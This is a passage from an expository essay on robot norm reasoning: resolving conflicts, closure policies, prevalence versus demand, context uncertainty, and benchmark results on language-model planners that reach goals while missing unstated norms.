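The robot needs other information to settle the conflict. Olson's calculus infers a person's beliefs from what she says over time, and for some conflicts the order of her statements affects the result. This makes sense for the library. If the manager puts up a sign that bans food and later rents the room out for a dinner, the rental is the better guide to what she now wants. If she rents out the room first and then says "no food in here", the robot should probably stop and ask her.

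The designer also has to decide how the robot should treat actions that no norm mentions, such as doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator. Permissive closure allows anything that no norm forbids, while prohibitive closure allows only what some norm permits. Olson implements his calculus under both. Permissive closure suits a robot whose possible mistakes are small. Prohibitive closure is safer, but it leaves the robot nearly useless unless someone has stored a lot of permissions. A designer could mix them, for example by using prohibitive closure for anything that involves touching a person and permissive closure for everything else.

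### Loading prescriptions and checking prohibitions

The reaction-time results suggest that a setting makes people quicker to accept prescriptions and permissions, but not prohibitions. Malle and colleagues had already proposed a similar distinction for robots in 2019. In their proposal, prescriptions generate goals, and stronger prescriptions generate goals with higher priority. Permissions confirm goals that the robot already has. Prohibitions stop it from pursuing a goal if doing so would involve a forbidden action or outcome.

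Malle and colleagues argue that a robot would ideally compare every course of action it considers with all its norms, but that the number of comparisons could become too large. A robot that can take any of 20 actions at each of five steps has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible plans. Comparing each with 1,000 prohibitions would take 3.2 billion checks. They therefore suggest that a robot be guided mainly by the prescriptions for its context, which are few and usually safe to pursue. Before pursuing any other goal, it could ask a person.

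The argument is weaker for simple prohibitions. "No running" applies to a single action, so the robot can check its 20 actions once against the 1,000 prohibitions, which takes only 20,000 comparisons, or even fewer if it files prohibitions by action. The combinatorial explosion is a real problem for prohibitions that depend on a sequence of actions, such as leaving the building with a book without checking it out first. It is also hard to recognise that an action falls under a prohibition. For example, a robot that photographs a shelf to find a missing book may not notice a reader asleep in front of the shelf.

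Unacceptable options often don't occur to people, but a robot's planning program may consider them. A robot told to clear an aisle quickly might consider pushing a reader's wheelchair out of the way or piling books against the fire exit. Some prohibitions therefore have to apply in every setting, and the robot has to check them even if they seem obvious to its designers.

A robot is unlikely to learn these prohibitions by watching people because, as Malle and colleagues observe, there is usually nothing to see when people respect a prohibition. A robot could spend years in a library without seeing anyone block the fire exit and still not know whether blocking it is allowed. Learning from its own mistakes would be bad for the people around it. Malle and colleagues recommend giving robots a starting set of legal, moral and social norms, which the robots then extend through instruction and observation.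 Olson adds a component that reasons about morality before the program adopts a norm from other people, which should make it harder for a badly behaved teacher to remove the basic prohibitions.

The list of prohibitions that hold everywhere should be short. Cutting a person open is forbidden to nearly everyone, for example, but surgical robots help surgeons do it. Designers can write such a list more easily for one robot in one role than for all robots.

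Prescriptions raise a different problem, because a robot can activate the right one and still not follow it. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro as planners for a simulated robot in 550 short scenarios. In each, the robot could reach its goal with or without breaking a norm that the instructions did not mention. The planners reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in 24.7 per cent.

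The planners failed most clearly on norms about what to do after using something. When the norm was to return a shared object or wash a used dish, they reached the goal in more than 60 per cent of trials but never followed the norm. A planner that works only towards the stated goal stops once it gets there. Giving the planner "wash what you use" as a separate goal should help. When Zhao and colleagues stated the rule, compliance rose to 50 per cent for returning objects and 42.7 per cent for washing dishes.

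As the hints became more explicit, the planners overlooked the norm less often, but they more often achieved either the goal or the norm at the expense of the other. Such failures rose from 6.8 per cent of trials without a hint to 21.9 per cent when the rule was stated. A robot therefore has to include both its prescriptions and its original task in the plan. Ribino and Lodato describe a system that does this by revising a plan it has already generated, adding actions that norms require and deleting undesirable ones.

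### How common a norm is and how strongly people demand it

Malle and colleagues recommend that a robot store a norm's prevalence and its normative demand as two separate numbers. The two usually rise and fall together, because people are more likely to obey what others insist on. But while a norm is changing, people may keep demanding something that fewer and fewer of them do. Prevalence can also be high when demand is modest. Nearly everyone takes a numbered ticket at a busy counter, since they would wait longer without one, but few people would scold a customer who forgot.

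Prevalence helps a robot predict what people will do, and demand helps it predict how much they would mind if it broke the norm. Suppose many library visitors take short phone calls at their desks, although nearly all of them disapprove when others do it. A robot that stored only prevalence would conclude that it could take calls there too.

Community agreement is a third quantity. The intervals that Sarathy and colleagues' program learns centre on agreement, so they do not show how often people comply or how much they would mind a violation. Malle has also proposed treating prevalence as uncertainty, expressed as a confidence interval around the estimate of demand. This is compact, but a norm that people demand strongly and often break would have a wide interval, and so might a norm that the robot has hardly any evidence about. The robot could then confuse the two, although it should ask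 people only about the second.

A robot can use people's words to learn how much a norm demands, because people rank these words consistently enough for Malle to distinguish five levels of strength for prescriptions and five for prohibitions. A librarian who says that eating is "frowned upon" is describing a weaker prohibition than one who says it is "forbidden". In the first study, people agreed more about the strength of prohibition words (the correlation between two randomly chosen people was about 0.59) than of prescription words (about 0.37). The gap was smaller when other participants rated similar words on a scale.

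Scolding is a less reliable clue. It shows that people care about a norm, but it happens only when someone breaks the norm. In a community where everyone complies, a robot would hear almost no disapproval and might conclude that nobody minds. It would hear little praise either, since people rarely praise others for standing in line. Malle and colleagues therefore think designers should supply a starting value for prevalence, which the robot can update by watching people and asking them about their norms. The same would be sensible for demand.

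Demand matters most when norms conflict. Malle and colleagues describe an algorithm by Kasenberg and Scheutz that keeps the total penalty for violations low. The penalty is larger if the norm is stronger or the violation lasts longer. Suppose the robot waiter is carrying soup when a guest begins a toast. Letting the soup go cold adds 1 point per minute, while serving takes one minute and adds 5 points if done during the toast. If the toast lasts three minutes, waiting adds 3 points and serving adds 5, so the robot should wait. If the toast lasts ten minutes, waiting adds 10 points, so the robot should quietly serve the soup. These penalties are invented and the result depends on them, but with a fixed ranking of the two norms the robot would do the same thing in both cases.

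### When the robot is not sure of the context

A robot will often be unsure which context it is in. If it uses only the norms of the most likely context, it can make a serious mistake when a less likely context has much stronger norms. Suppose a cleaning robot outside a reading room estimates an 80 per cent chance that the room is empty and a 20 per cent chance that students are taking an exam inside. If it acts on the likelier context, it will start vacuuming. Suppose also that the robot loses 10 points for disturbing an exam and 1 point for going to look first. The expected loss from vacuuming straight away is 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, so the robot should look first. It should vacuum without looking only if the chance of an exam is below 10 per cent.

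For this calculation, the robot has to keep track of several possible contexts and what the norms require in each. An adapted version of the whole-context model can do this, as long as the robot does not discard the less likely contexts too early.

Designers can also reduce the uncertainty. Malle and colleagues suggest using robots in places with few possible contexts, such as a nursing home or a cafeteria, and giving them a list of reliable signs of each context. A cafeteria robot could check for trays and a queue instead of analysing everything in view.

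When signs are not enough, the robot can ask. But asking can itself break a norm, as when a robot speaks up in an exam room to find out whether it should be quiet. It could instead ask a member of staff in the corridor or send a message. Arnold and Scheutz (2022), in *Extended Norms*, suggest that what counts as a normative context may itself need negotiation. For example, the staff may not have decided yet which library rules apply to a wedding, and then the robot has no answer to look up.

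### Does a language model make the index unnecessary?

Instead of using an explicit index, a robot could ask a language model to judge each situation afresh. There is a theoretical case that people work in a similar way. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models people as acting by completing patterns, as language models do, in effect answering the question "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" On this view, a list of norms for a library describes what people do there, but nobody has to look it up.

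Two recent studies suggest that models benefit a great deal from being given the relevant norms. Abrams and colleagues gave language models thousands of ambiguous requests like the one about the mugs. GPT-4.1 picked the object that the norm indicated in 57 per cent of cases when it had only a description of the scene, and in 99.6 per cent when it also had a list of norms and a formal description of the scene. Adding the formal description alone made little difference. Across the 12 models they tested, the average rose from 44 to 71 per cent.

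However, people chose the object that the norm pointed to, and no other, about half the time, so a score of 57 per cent may not mean that the model understood norms much worse than people do. Abrams and colleagues also built the test from the same few norms that they put on the list, so somebody had already chosen which norms mattered. The study is good evidence that a model can apply norms from a short, relevant list, but it does not show how a robot would obtain such a list.

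Zhao and colleagues came closer to testing that. Using only Gemini 3 Pro, they compared how the planner performed with different kinds of help.

| Help given to the planner | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Broad category, such as traffic rules | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| A written description of relevant facts in the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
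| Five general norms from a large database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A hint written by a smaller model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

The database, NormBank, has about 150,000 entries, but retrieving norms from it barely improved compliance. A large database of norms is of little use to a robot that can't reliably find the right ones. Nobody independently checked whether the retrieved norms were relevant, so the search may have caused the poor result.

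The description of the scene helped nearly as much as the rule itself, although it mentioned no norm. The planner apparently already knew most of the norms but failed to connect them to what it saw. However, the people who wrote the descriptions selected the facts that bore on the task. A description that picks out the sign on one door from everything else in view already does much of what an index would do, so the result is not clear evidence for or against an index. It does suggest that a robot should index norms by the features that make them relevant, not by place alone.

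Zhao and colleagues trained the smaller model to write hints from the camera image and the goal, and it identified the right norm in 67.3 per cent of scenarios. When the model had only the goal, its hints led the planner to follow the norm more often than with no help (36.7 per cent, compared with 21.6), but the planner reached its goal less than half as often, in 31.6 per cent of trials. Hints that fit the task but ignore the scene can apparently make a robot follow norms more often while keeping it from finishing its task.

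The scenarios are simulated and short, and newer models may do better without help. Even then, there are some reasons to store norms explicitly. Malle and colleagues note that a system that has learned only how to behave cannot state the norm it is following or recognise that two norms conflict. If a library changes its rule about food, staff can edit an explicit norm in a minute and see that the change has taken effect. If a model judges each case instead, staff would have to test its answers to check the change, and Abrams and colleagues found that models were inconsistent even between nearly identical scenes.

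Nobody can write down a norm for every case, though, and a model can judge cases that no one foresaw. Some designs therefore combine the two. *SONAR* (Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad, 2024) describes a robot architecture that combines language models with explicit reasoning about the robot's beliefs, goals and intentions, and with fuzzy logic, which handles statements that are true to a degree. A designer using this approach could store the strongly demanded norms and the prohibitions that hold everywhere, and leave the rest to the model.

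Researchers could measure what an explicit store of norms adds by running the same planner with and without one. The store would be small, taken from the listing experiments, and filed by setting, role and event. The test should include ordinary scenes and mixed ones like the wedding in the library, where a store filed by setting alone would probably make the planner do worse. If the planner did equally well without the store in both kinds of scene, the main reason left to keep it would be that people can read and correct it.
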